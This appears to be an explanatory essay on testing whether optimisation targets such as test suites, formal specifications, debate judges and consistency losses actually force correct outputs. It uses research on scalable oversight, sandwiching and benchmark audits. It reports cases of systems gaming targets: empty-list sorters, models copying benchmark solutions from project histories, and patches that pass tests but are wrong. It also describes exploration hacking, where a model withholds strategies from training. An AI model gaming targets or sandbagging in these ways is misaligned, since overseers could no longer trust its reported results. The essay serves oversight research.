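# Testing whether an optimisation target that narrows a model's outputs also makes them correct

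## The difference between narrowing outputs and making them correct

An optimisation target is a score or condition that developers use to train a system or select its outputs, such as passing a test suite or winning a judge's approval. Developers rely on targets because they can compute a score for any output but often cannot compute whether it is correct. Most targets rule out many wrong outputs, but the outputs that remain may still be wrong.

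A program that must sort the list 3, 1, 2 might be given the target "the output is in ascending order". This target rejects most lists, including 3, 1, 2. It accepts 1, 2, 3, but it also accepts 1, 1, 1 and the empty list, which has no two items out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list but still allows 1, 1, 1. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) uses this length condition as its example of a partial postcondition (a postcondition is a formal statement of what must hold of a program's output). If the output must also contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, only 1, 2, 3 is accepted.

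GenProg repairs faulty programs by imitating evolution. It varies the code, favours the variants that pass the most tests, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that when MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg on a broken sorting program, with tests that checked only for sorted order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

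A condition on which items the output contains does not help if it is written slightly wrong. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs that they meet them. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification requires ascending order, and requires that a number be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. A number missing from the output occurs there zero times, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false and the clause holds, even if the number is in the input. One model wrote a program that returned the empty list for every input, and proved that it met the specification. The task's own example input contains six distinct numbers, and any selection of them in ascending order satisfies the specification, so 64 outputs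 pass, of which only one is correct.

Such gaps are not rare. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful outputs by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found defects in the reference specifications of two published benchmarks, 16 of 189 in *VERINA* (2025) and 18 of 161 in CLEVER. In 28 of those 34 cases the specification was too weak, even though these specifications cover short programming exercises and their only purpose is to state what counts as correct.

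### Constraining and forcing

Let $x$ be a question, $Y$ the set of possible outputs, $C(x)$ the set of correct ones, and $s(x,y)$ the score of output $y$ on the target. Write $s^*(x)$ for the highest score that any output reaches. The near-best set is

$$N_\delta(x) = \{\, y \in Y : s(x,y) \ge s^*(x) - \delta \,\},$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance, since real optimisers seldom land exactly on the maximum. For a pass/fail target that some output can pass, $\delta$ is zero and the near-best set is simply everything that passes.

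- The target *constrains* outputs on $x$ if $N_\delta(x)$ is smaller than $Y$.
- The target *forces* correctness on $x$ if $N_\delta(x)$ lies inside $C(x)$.

A specification can constrain outputs a little or a lot, since excluding a single output is enough to constrain. *Spec-Harness* (2026) discusses a model-written specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter. For lowercase input, it requires only that the result be some capital letter, and for all other input it allows anything. An existing measure called the completeness rate gives this specification 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an empty specification and 0.94 for an exact one. The specification therefore rules out some outputs but still allows wrong ones, such as turning "a" into "Q".

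In a closely related pair of definitions, Feng and colleagues call a postcondition sound if it accepts every intended output and complete if it rejects every unintended one. A complete pass/fail target forces correctness, even if it is unsound and also rejects some good answers. The two properties also differ when measured. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) found that completeness lagged well behind correctness in model-written postconditions, and that drawing more samples improved both without closing the gap.

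The meaning of *unsound* varies between papers. *VERINA* uses it for a postcondition that accepts wrong outputs, which is nearly the reverse of Feng and colleagues' usage. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) follows *VERINA*'s convention. One of its examples is a specification that checks whether a rectangle is feasible but not whether it is optimal.

A *false pass* is a wrong output that satisfies the target at least as well as the best correct output. One false pass on $x$ refutes the claim that the target forces correctness on $x$. Failing to find one does not prove the claim unless the search covered every possible output.

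Nobody can check every question, so the practical claim is weaker. It is that, for a given kind of question, the optimised system's *false-pass rate*, the share of questions on which it gives a false pass, stays below a stated bound $\varepsilon$. Measuring this rate requires an *answer key*, a set of correct answers that the experimenter knows and keeps out of the process under test. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build their safety argument for a hypothetical research system around a similar bound, though theirs covers all mistakes. They accept a nonzero error rate only where a few errors cannot do much damage.

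The false-pass rate depends on both the target and the optimiser. A programmer who writes an ordinary sorting routine will have a false-pass rate of zero on "ascending order", even though many wrong outputs would also meet that target. Those wrong outputs start to matter when something searches for high scores.

### Selection, training, judges and markets

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard developers have selected or trained outputs for the target. The simplest way to apply it is *best-of-n*: draw $n$ outputs from a model, score each one, and keep the highest. Suppose a false pass outscores every correct answer, so best-of-n will select it over any of them whenever it is drawn. If it turns up on average once in 500 draws, it has about a 2% chance of appearing among 10 draws and about an 86% chance among 1,000.

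In *reinforcement learning*, the target scores the model's outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares this to a search for some $x$ such that $H(q,x)$ holds, where $q$ is the question and $H$ is the check that accepts or rejects $x$. An $x$ can pass this check without being correct. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises without the correctness it was meant to track.

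Many questions have no test suite, so a person or model, called the *judge*, provides the score. Experimenters usually pick a judge who is weaker or knows less than the system being judged, to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

*Debate* is a game in which two players argue before a judge and each earns a reward by winning. In Irving and colleagues' version, both players see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question.

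In *consultancy*, the one-sided comparison, a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that experimenters commonly assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

An *equilibrium* is a state of a game in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Theoretical results about debate typically describe play at equilibrium, but training may not end at an equilibrium.

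A *prediction market* pays traders for moving a price towards the outcome the organisers use to settle it. If a contract pays 1 when a claim is true and 0 otherwise, a trader who thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true expects to profit by buying below 0.70. When nobody will ever learn the truth, the organisers have to settle the contract on something else, such as a judge's verdict, so traders have reason to forecast the verdict.

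### What average accuracy can show

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after optimisation for some target it answers 900 correctly. A target unrelated to correctness would not produce a jump of that size, so the jump is good evidence that the target penalises wrong outputs more than right ones. It is very little evidence about the other 100 questions. On some of them a wrong answer may score highest, in which case further optimisation will keep them wrong. Further optimisation may also make some of the 900 wrong, if the system had not yet found wrong answers to them that score well. In the first debate experiment of Irving and colleagues, agents argued over images before a weak classifier. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, which still left about one answer in nine wrong.

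High accuracy alone doesn't show that a target makes outputs correct, because the model might be just as accurate without it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model can choose any answer and the judge always believes it. Every output gets the top score, so the target doesn't narrow the outputs at all. Yet in the paper's test on a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose which answer to argue for and picked the correct one over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well on judge accuracy, but that accuracy would come entirely from the model.

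The choice of comparison can also create an apparent gain. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that "debate beats consultancy" means that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate did better, but says consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. *Confirmation bias* describes earlier experiments in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate. The gap between debate and consultancy could therefore widen as models improve, even if debate gets no better.

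Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring incentives instead. Their agent score difference is

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot,$$

where $p_\top$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 the difference is about 0.29, so truth pays better. This is closer to what forcing is about, because it compares the scores of right and wrong outputs directly. But they report it as an average over questions, and an average can be comfortably positive while falsehood pays better on a tenth of them. They name the worst case as an important direction for future work, since a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for a catastrophe.

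### Three reasons for a wrong output

The errors that remain after optimisation do not all count against the target. When a sorting program gives a wrong answer, one of three things may have gone wrong:

1. **The target admits the output.** The program returned 1, 1, 1, and "ascending order" accepts it. More optimisation will not help here, and the remedy is a better target. AI safety researchers call this reward misspecification.
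2. **The optimiser never reached the best outputs.** The program returned 3, 1, 2, which the target rejects, but the search had found nothing better when it stopped. In the experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine models found an accepted program and proof for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny and only 27% in Lean. They put the Lean figure down mostly to what the models had trained on, so it is not a verdict on the Lean specifications.
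3. **The system behaves differently on new questions.** The program sorts every list of the length it met in development and scrambles longer ones. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were poisonous. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, and the networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating. Their choices were correct, and in a random order the same rule would have been useless.

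An experimenter with an answer key can partly separate these cases by scoring the wrong output and the correct answer on the same target. If the wrong output scores at least as high, the error comes from the target. If it scores lower, the error comes from the optimiser or from unfamiliar questions, and comparing error rates on familiar and unfamiliar questions helps to tell which.

The safety argument of Buhl and colleagues makes a similar division. A developer would separately defend the claims that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, that the system errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases in any such equilibrium, and that the error rate does not rise above a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$ in deployment. Only the second claim concerns what the target allows. The first can fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain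 high-scoring strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say they do not currently know how to rule this out robustly. Exploration hacking can also undermine a test of the target, because a model that holds back may never produce the false passes that the experimenter is looking for.

### Where the evidence comes from

No standard test for forcing exists, and the relevant evidence is spread across several fields that measure different things. Software verification comes closest, because its researchers can often search directly for a wrong output that a specification accepts. In evolutionary computation, Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, which is enough to show that false passes happen but not how often. Debate researchers have mostly reported judge accuracy, while work on markets and games offers theorems about equilibrium. Even within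 the study of AI oversight, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say the field lacks a systematic way to compare its proposals. Their own benchmark is a first attempt, which they tried on 100 school maths questions with one judge model.

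## Stating the claim and obtaining correct answers to test it against

The false-pass rate depends on the questions, the target and the optimiser, so a claim about it means little until someone has fixed all of these. An experimenter who leaves them open can drop an awkward class of questions afterwards, or settle for a weaker optimiser, and the claim will survive almost any result. Six items belong on paper before anyone collects data:

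- the kind of question, including its source and how hard it is for the model
- the target, down to the judge's identity and prompt
- the optimiser and its strength, such as best-of-64 or a number of training steps
- what counts as a correct output, and who or what decides
- the tolerated false-pass rate $\varepsilon$
- the result that would refute the claim

The judge's prompt belongs on this list because it can change the result a lot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well a judge told correct programs from incorrect ones. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points under one judge prompt and by 7.3 points under a simpler one.

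A complete claim for a judge-scored mathematics task could read as follows.

The claim is that when judge J is used to choose among 64 solutions written by model M, the chosen solution is wrong on at most 2% of problems. The problems are competition problems with a single integer answer, published after M's training data ended, that M gets wrong on at least 20% of single attempts. J is a smaller model with a fixed prompt. It reads the problem and one solution at a time and outputs a probability that the final answer is right. The experimenter keeps the solution with the highest probability. A solution is correct if its final integer matches the answer in a checked key. In a random sample of 500 such problems, 16 or more wrong choices would refute the claim.

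If the true rate were exactly 2%, 16 or more would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Four or fewer would be about as unlikely, so the experimenter could count that result as support. Anything from 5 to 15 would be inconclusive. The condition about single attempts is needed because a model that always answers correctly gives the judge no wrong solutions to reject.

A wrong kept solution counts as a false pass only if no correct solution outscores it, and the 64 attempts may not include a correct one. The experimenter therefore writes, say, three correct solutions to each problem where the kept solution was wrong, and has the judge score those too. Another, better-written correct solution might still have outscored the wrong one, so the count of false passes may be slightly too high.

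### Keeping the key out of the score

In the example, the answer key is not used to choose which solution to keep. If the judge could see the key, the target would be agreement with it. Optimising for that would produce correct answers, but would not show whether optimising for the judge's unaided approval also produces them.

The answer key can also affect the score indirectly. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes early debate experiments in which the judge was a version of the language model Claude 2 that researchers had trained on correct answers to the task, so it had already been exposed to some of the key's information. That is acceptable if developers will also have checked answers to train the real judge on, but they won't have any for questions that nobody can check. Bowman plans to train judges where answers are checkable and then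 move them to harder subjects, and he calls it a big open question whether the skill transfers.

Models sometimes find the answer key. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can repair real software projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped it after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Experimenters can also leak the answer key by rewording prompts until accuracy on the test questions goes up. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they limited their rounds of prompt-writing for this reason.

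Judge-scored targets are meant for questions without answer keys, since a developer with a perfect key could use it to score outputs directly. A competition problem is a stand-in for such questions. The experimenter acts as if the answers were unknown, then uses them to check the judge. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, warns against making the stand-in too easy. Go is a poor choice, in her view, because winning and losing already give a precise training signal. She prefers "fuzzy" tasks such as giving advice or summarising, where no program can compute the score. Elasky and colleagues instead used code and logic puzzles so that they could check every verdict against a reliable answer. Applying results from such tasks to tasks without a key requires further argument.

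### Sandwiching

Cotra also proposed *sandwiching*, a way to get an answer key for fuzzy tasks. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group supplies the standard for judging that work. In one of her examples, expert programmers first train a model to write short functions. People who cannot code then try to train a model that performs as well, using any process that doesn't require them to code. In another, each overseer speaks only English or only French and has at most a dictionary for the other language. A reader commented that the experts, and any data from them, should be completely absent from training, and Cotra agreed, saying she should have stressed this more.

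*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then check whether the non-experts were right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again, aiming for a method that works on the first attempt without experts to correct it. Each time they repeat the outer loop, the experts' knowledge influences the choice of method a little, so the final measurement needs questions that were not used in any earlier round.

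Their own experiment was a simplified version. Participants could chat with a language model but not retrain it, and existing answer labels replaced the experts. One task, MMLU, uses exam questions, many of them specialised. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story.

| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
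|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together did better than either alone, but the results on confidence are more useful for a claim about forcing. Bowman and colleagues also combined the participants' votes, weighted by confidence. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. So nearly one in five of the MMLU answers that fully satisfied the overseers was wrong, and nobody had yet optimised the model to satisfy the overseers. In some transcripts, participants accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they had no good way to check it.

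The experiment also departed from strict sandwiching by showing participants the correct answer after each question, which let them find out which of their strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues point out that this removes a central difficulty, since real overseers must decide for themselves when a method is reliable enough to use. The feedback does not seem to have taught participants much, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The researchers also left out two of the ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% without help and so were not weak overseers.

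### Hiding information or using a less able judge

The overseers in that experiment were weak for different reasons on the two tasks. On QuALITY they hadn't read the story, so they mostly asked the model for quotations and searched the text to confirm them. On MMLU they could see the whole question but lacked the knowledge to answer it, and they could not look up the model's claims. Some participants tested whether the model's answers were consistent by asking about each option separately as a true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between.

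Many debate experiments hide the story from the judge, who sees only short excerpts that the debaters choose. This gives experimenters a good answer key, because anyone can check it by reading the story for half an hour. It also lets them control the gap between what the debaters and the judge know, and that gap remains with more capable judges because they still haven't read the story.

The drawback is that one quotation may settle the question. If the debaters disagree about whether a character attended a party, and one of them quotes the line that places him elsewhere, the judge needs no skill at weighing arguments. Bowman notes in his talk that if a debate on these stories runs long enough, the debaters will quote the whole text, and the judge can read it and ignore the debate. Elasky and colleagues say that in earlier studies debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge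 could see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence. A good result with a hidden story therefore shows that debate gets decisive facts to the judge, but it leaves open what happens when the judge has all the facts and cannot follow the reasoning, as with a long proof that contains one false step.

To study that case, the experimenter picks a less able judge and hides nothing from it. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues used, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it assessed, could solve 62.5%. The judge saw both the puzzle and the proposed answer, so a critic could not improve its verdicts by revealing a hidden passage.

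This design has its own weaknesses. The judge may copy the critic's verdict without checking it, so accurate verdicts alone do not prove that the judge examined anything. Elasky and colleagues found signs of such copying. The gap in ability is also hard to set. In one of their programming pairings, the judge solved 65.2% of problems and the debater 73.7%, which poorly represents people supervising a system far more capable than they are. Their judges and critics also always came from the same family of models, so both may miss errors that a judge from another family might catch.

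Differences in human expertise give a more realistic gap. Bowman describes GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions written by people with PhD-level training. Another specialist in the same subfield can answer them, but specialists from other fields do badly even after half an hour or more with a search engine. However, the answer key depends on a few specialists agreeing, and there is no text in which to look up the answers.

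### Errors in the key

If the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, a system that answers every question correctly will appear to fail 5% of the time. That exceeds the 2% bound in the example claim, so the claim would appear to be refuted even though the target let no wrong answers through.

If $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels, $e$ is the system's true error rate on the correctly labelled questions, and its answers never happen to match a wrong label, then the apparent error rate is

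$$a = \eta + (1-\eta)\,e.$$

With $\eta = 0.05$ and $e = 0.01$ this gives 5.95%, and about five in six of the apparent errors belong to the key.

Choosing hard questions raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong labels, and the experimenter keeps only the problems that the model seems to get wrong fairly often. Almost all of the 50 will remain, because every correct answer to them is marked wrong. If 300 problems remain in total, the share of wrong labels has risen from 5% to about 17%. The condition on single attempts in the example claim has this effect. The experimenter's correct solutions offer some protection, since nobody can write a sound solution that ends in the wrong number, and trying to do so will often expose the bad label.

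Error rates in published benchmarks are often well above 5%. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 software repair tasks in which a model's code counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each task before it was included. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. According to OpenAI, at least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set.

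OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports auditing the full set and estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some tests required the original programmers' class names, which a model could only guess or remember. The two estimates differ enough that an experimenter should treat the answer key's error rate as uncertain too.

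Elasky and colleagues had planned to use BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, but an audit in which language models did most of the reviewing flagged 646 of them (57%). One task specifies a series as long as the number of days in a range, including both end dates. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test requires nine. Another test requires three files with identical names, which no file system allows. Elasky and colleagues dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because of bad labels, and repaired the labels of a fourth set, IMO AnswerBench.

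Some label errors make a target look better than it is. The audit of BigCodeBench found 358 cases of faulty tests and 243 of tests so weak that trivial programs pass. Because weak tests mark wrong outputs as correct, an experimenter who rechecks only the apparent failures will remove the errors that count against the target and leave those that count in its favour. It is fairer to also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes, using reviewers who do not know which group each item came from.

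Bad labels can also distort a comparison between two targets, because they may affect one more than the other. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, the judge appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. They traced the difference to the faulty tasks. Debaters argued well for programs that met the written specification, and the judge approved them, but the programs failed the tests.

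### Correct answers and correct reasoning

Checking a solution's final answer against a key doesn't show whether the reasoning is valid. Elasky and colleagues ran trial debates on mathematics problems that illustrate this. In one, a model misread a puzzle about giving sweets to 25 students and answered 300. The critic found the arithmetic sound and approved the solution, but the official answer was different. In another, a model had to find the largest possible value of a ratio and assumed, without proof, that a sequence falling in equal steps would produce it. The whole solution depended on this assumption, and the critic accepted it. The final number was correct, so a grader using the key would mark the solution correct despite the missing proof.

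Lucky guesses add to the problem. On questions with four options, a system that guesses a fifth of the time gets 5% of all questions right by luck. Correct guesses are much rarer with integer answers, which is one reason to prefer them in the example claim, but a model can still reach the right integer through an unproved step.

Whether the second solution is a false pass depends on what the claim counts as correct. Under the example claim it is a success, because only the integer matters. A developer who wants proofs that people can rely on would have to count it as a false pass, and would need a key that covers the steps, such as expert grading against a written rubric. That key costs more and will contain more disputed labels. Elasky and colleagues left final-answer mathematics out of the paper's reported results for this reason, though their post includes it. They chose programs and grid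 puzzles because the output is all anyone wants from those tasks. If a program meets its specification, it doesn't matter how the model wrote it.

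## Searching for wrong outputs that satisfy the target

Before training anything, an experimenter can try to construct a false pass, which is a wrong output that satisfies the target. The experimenter writes a wrong output, or has a program search for one, and compares its score with that of the best correct output available. Of the ways to test a target, this takes the fewest resources, because it needs only the scoring rule and some questions with known answers.

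Finding even one wrong output that satisfies the target shows that the target does not guarantee correctness, though the optimised system may still rarely produce such outputs. A failed search is harder to interpret, because unless we know how good the searcher is, we can't tell whether no such outputs exist or the searcher missed them.

### Ten questions and 1,048,576 labellings

Logical consistency is an attractive target when nobody can check the answers, because true statements never contradict each other. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions give twenty statements if each question becomes a claim and its negation, such as "cats are mammals" and "cats are not mammals". A system can label these twenty statements true or false in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 ways.

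If the target requires opposite labels within each pair, each pair has two possible labellings instead of four, so $2^{10}$ = 1,024 labellings remain. This excludes over 99.9% of the possibilities, but only one of the remaining labellings is entirely correct. Starting from the correct labelling, swapping the two labels in any pair produces a wrong labelling that still satisfies the target. Swapping them in all ten pairs makes every label wrong, and the labelling still satisfies the target.

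The 1,024 labellings that remain get half of the statements right on average, the same as the ones excluded from the original million. Asking more questions excludes a larger percentage of labellings without helping to identify the correct one. With twenty questions, consistency excludes all but about one labelling in a million, but 1,048,576 labellings still pass and only one is correct.

Logic alone cannot reduce the number of consistent sets of answers below 1,024, even if the system must also label compound statements of the form "A and B". The compound statements do rule out reversing every label. If A is true and B is false, the compound is false, and reversing all three labels would make "A and B" true while A was false. But reversing only the ten original answers and then working out the compound labels from them gives a consistent set again. Because the questions are unrelated, compound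 labels can be worked out in the same way for each of the 1,024 sets.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to look for knowledge inside a language model, as distinct from what the model writes. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question $q_i$ into two texts, $x_i^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x_i^-$ with the answer "No". It runs the model on both and records the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. CCS then subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A *probe*, a weighted sum of the resulting numbers squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, assigns each text a probability $p$ of being true. The subtraction is meant to stop the probe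 from simply detecting the last word.

Training chooses the weights that minimise this loss, which contains no correct answers:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that assigned 0.5 to every text would satisfy this term, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero.

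Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and probes trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two readings.

They had argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. Let $h(q_i)$ be 0 or 1 according to any rule, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. The first term becomes $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second is also zero, because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. A sum of squares cannot be negative,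 so all 1,024 consistent sets of answers to the ten questions achieve the best possible loss.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any chosen question, replacing each of the two probabilities, p, with 1 − p reverses the answer but doesn't change a symmetrical version of the loss.

The theorems do not establish which of these probes training will find. A real probe can only use weighted sums of activations, which may not be able to express an arbitrary rule. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added a feature to the data that a probe could use to satisfy the target with wrong outputs. They took film reviews that a probe should classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With the language model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. CCS results depended on the probe's random starting weights, and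 many of the 50 runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS runs then gave the wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics, so checking only the other topics would have missed the error.

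Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict. This suggests that consistency contributed little to CCS's accuracy, and that both methods were finding whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes truth.

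### Coherence and what the model already knows

Newer methods get much better results by adding a second condition. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a language model finds *mutually predictable*. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to the remaining label. If $\mathcal{P}(D)$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities for a labelled set $D$, and $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts logical contradictions, the score is

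$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. On school maths solutions, models trained on ICM's labels reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for CCS and 78.1% for training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9%, 63.0% and 92.0%.

An obvious way to score well on mutual predictability without being correct is to give every example the same label. Wen and colleagues found that this almost always happened on one dataset, where the task was to choose the better of two responses, A and B, if they left out the logical condition that A and B cannot each be better than the other. For maths, the condition only rules out two different answers to a problem both being true, so labelling every solution false satisfies it. An experimenter with an answer key could test whether this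 labelling outscores the correct one by computing $U$ for both.

Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected ICM to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Many other notions of a good poem are just as coherent, and nothing led the model to this one.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work when they do. In it, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues define coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives to a set of answers. In the example of ten questions, the model assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 consistent sets, and maximising coherence picks the most probable. That set is correct only if the model already gave the correct answers the highest joint probability. Qiu and colleagues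 show that the guarantee on accuracy is best when the model's probabilities are close to the process that generated the correct answers. On this account, maximising coherence extracts knowledge of the correct answers that the model gained in pretraining.

If so, coherence should fail when another feature is more prominent to the model than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this by adding features to maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

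They also used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Confidence was not a useful warning sign either. On a mixture of maths solutions and claims about political values, the methods were about as confident about the value claims, which have no correct answer, as about the maths.

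Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model. Instead of ICM, they used a prompting method that needs less compute. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had compared the two methods in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* and found that their labels were similarly accurate. The results from Canavan and colleagues therefore make failures of ICM itself likely, but do not demonstrate them directly.

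Another kind of consistency is agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question. A model that makes the same mistake every time satisfies this target with a wrong answer. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes how training on the majority answer reinforces such mistakes. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is not yet settled when training without correct labels works.

### Programs that pass their tests and are wrong

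Unit tests run a program on particular inputs and check the results. Passing them is much stronger evidence of correct behaviour than consistency is, but only on the inputs that someone thought to include. To look for wrong programs that pass, an experimenter can run more tests or compare each program with a reference program known to be correct. If the two behave differently on any input, a person decides whether the difference is a mistake.

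In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches, or code changes, that three AI tools had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues also ran all the other test files in each project, 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

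They then built PatchDiff, a program that looks for differences in behaviour between each patch and the programmers' fix. It traces which functions lead to the changed code and selects up to ten of them. For each function, it gives a language model both versions and prompts it to write tests that one version passes and the other fails. It runs every promising test 20 times on each version to discard tests whose results vary by chance. PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

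One of these patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a setting called "evaluate" was off, SymPy failed to create a point with ordinary coordinates and gave an error saying the coordinates were imaginary. The programmers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The AI tool's patch instead skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff then generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while the setting is off. The AI tool's version accepts this point, which the programmers' version correctly rejects.

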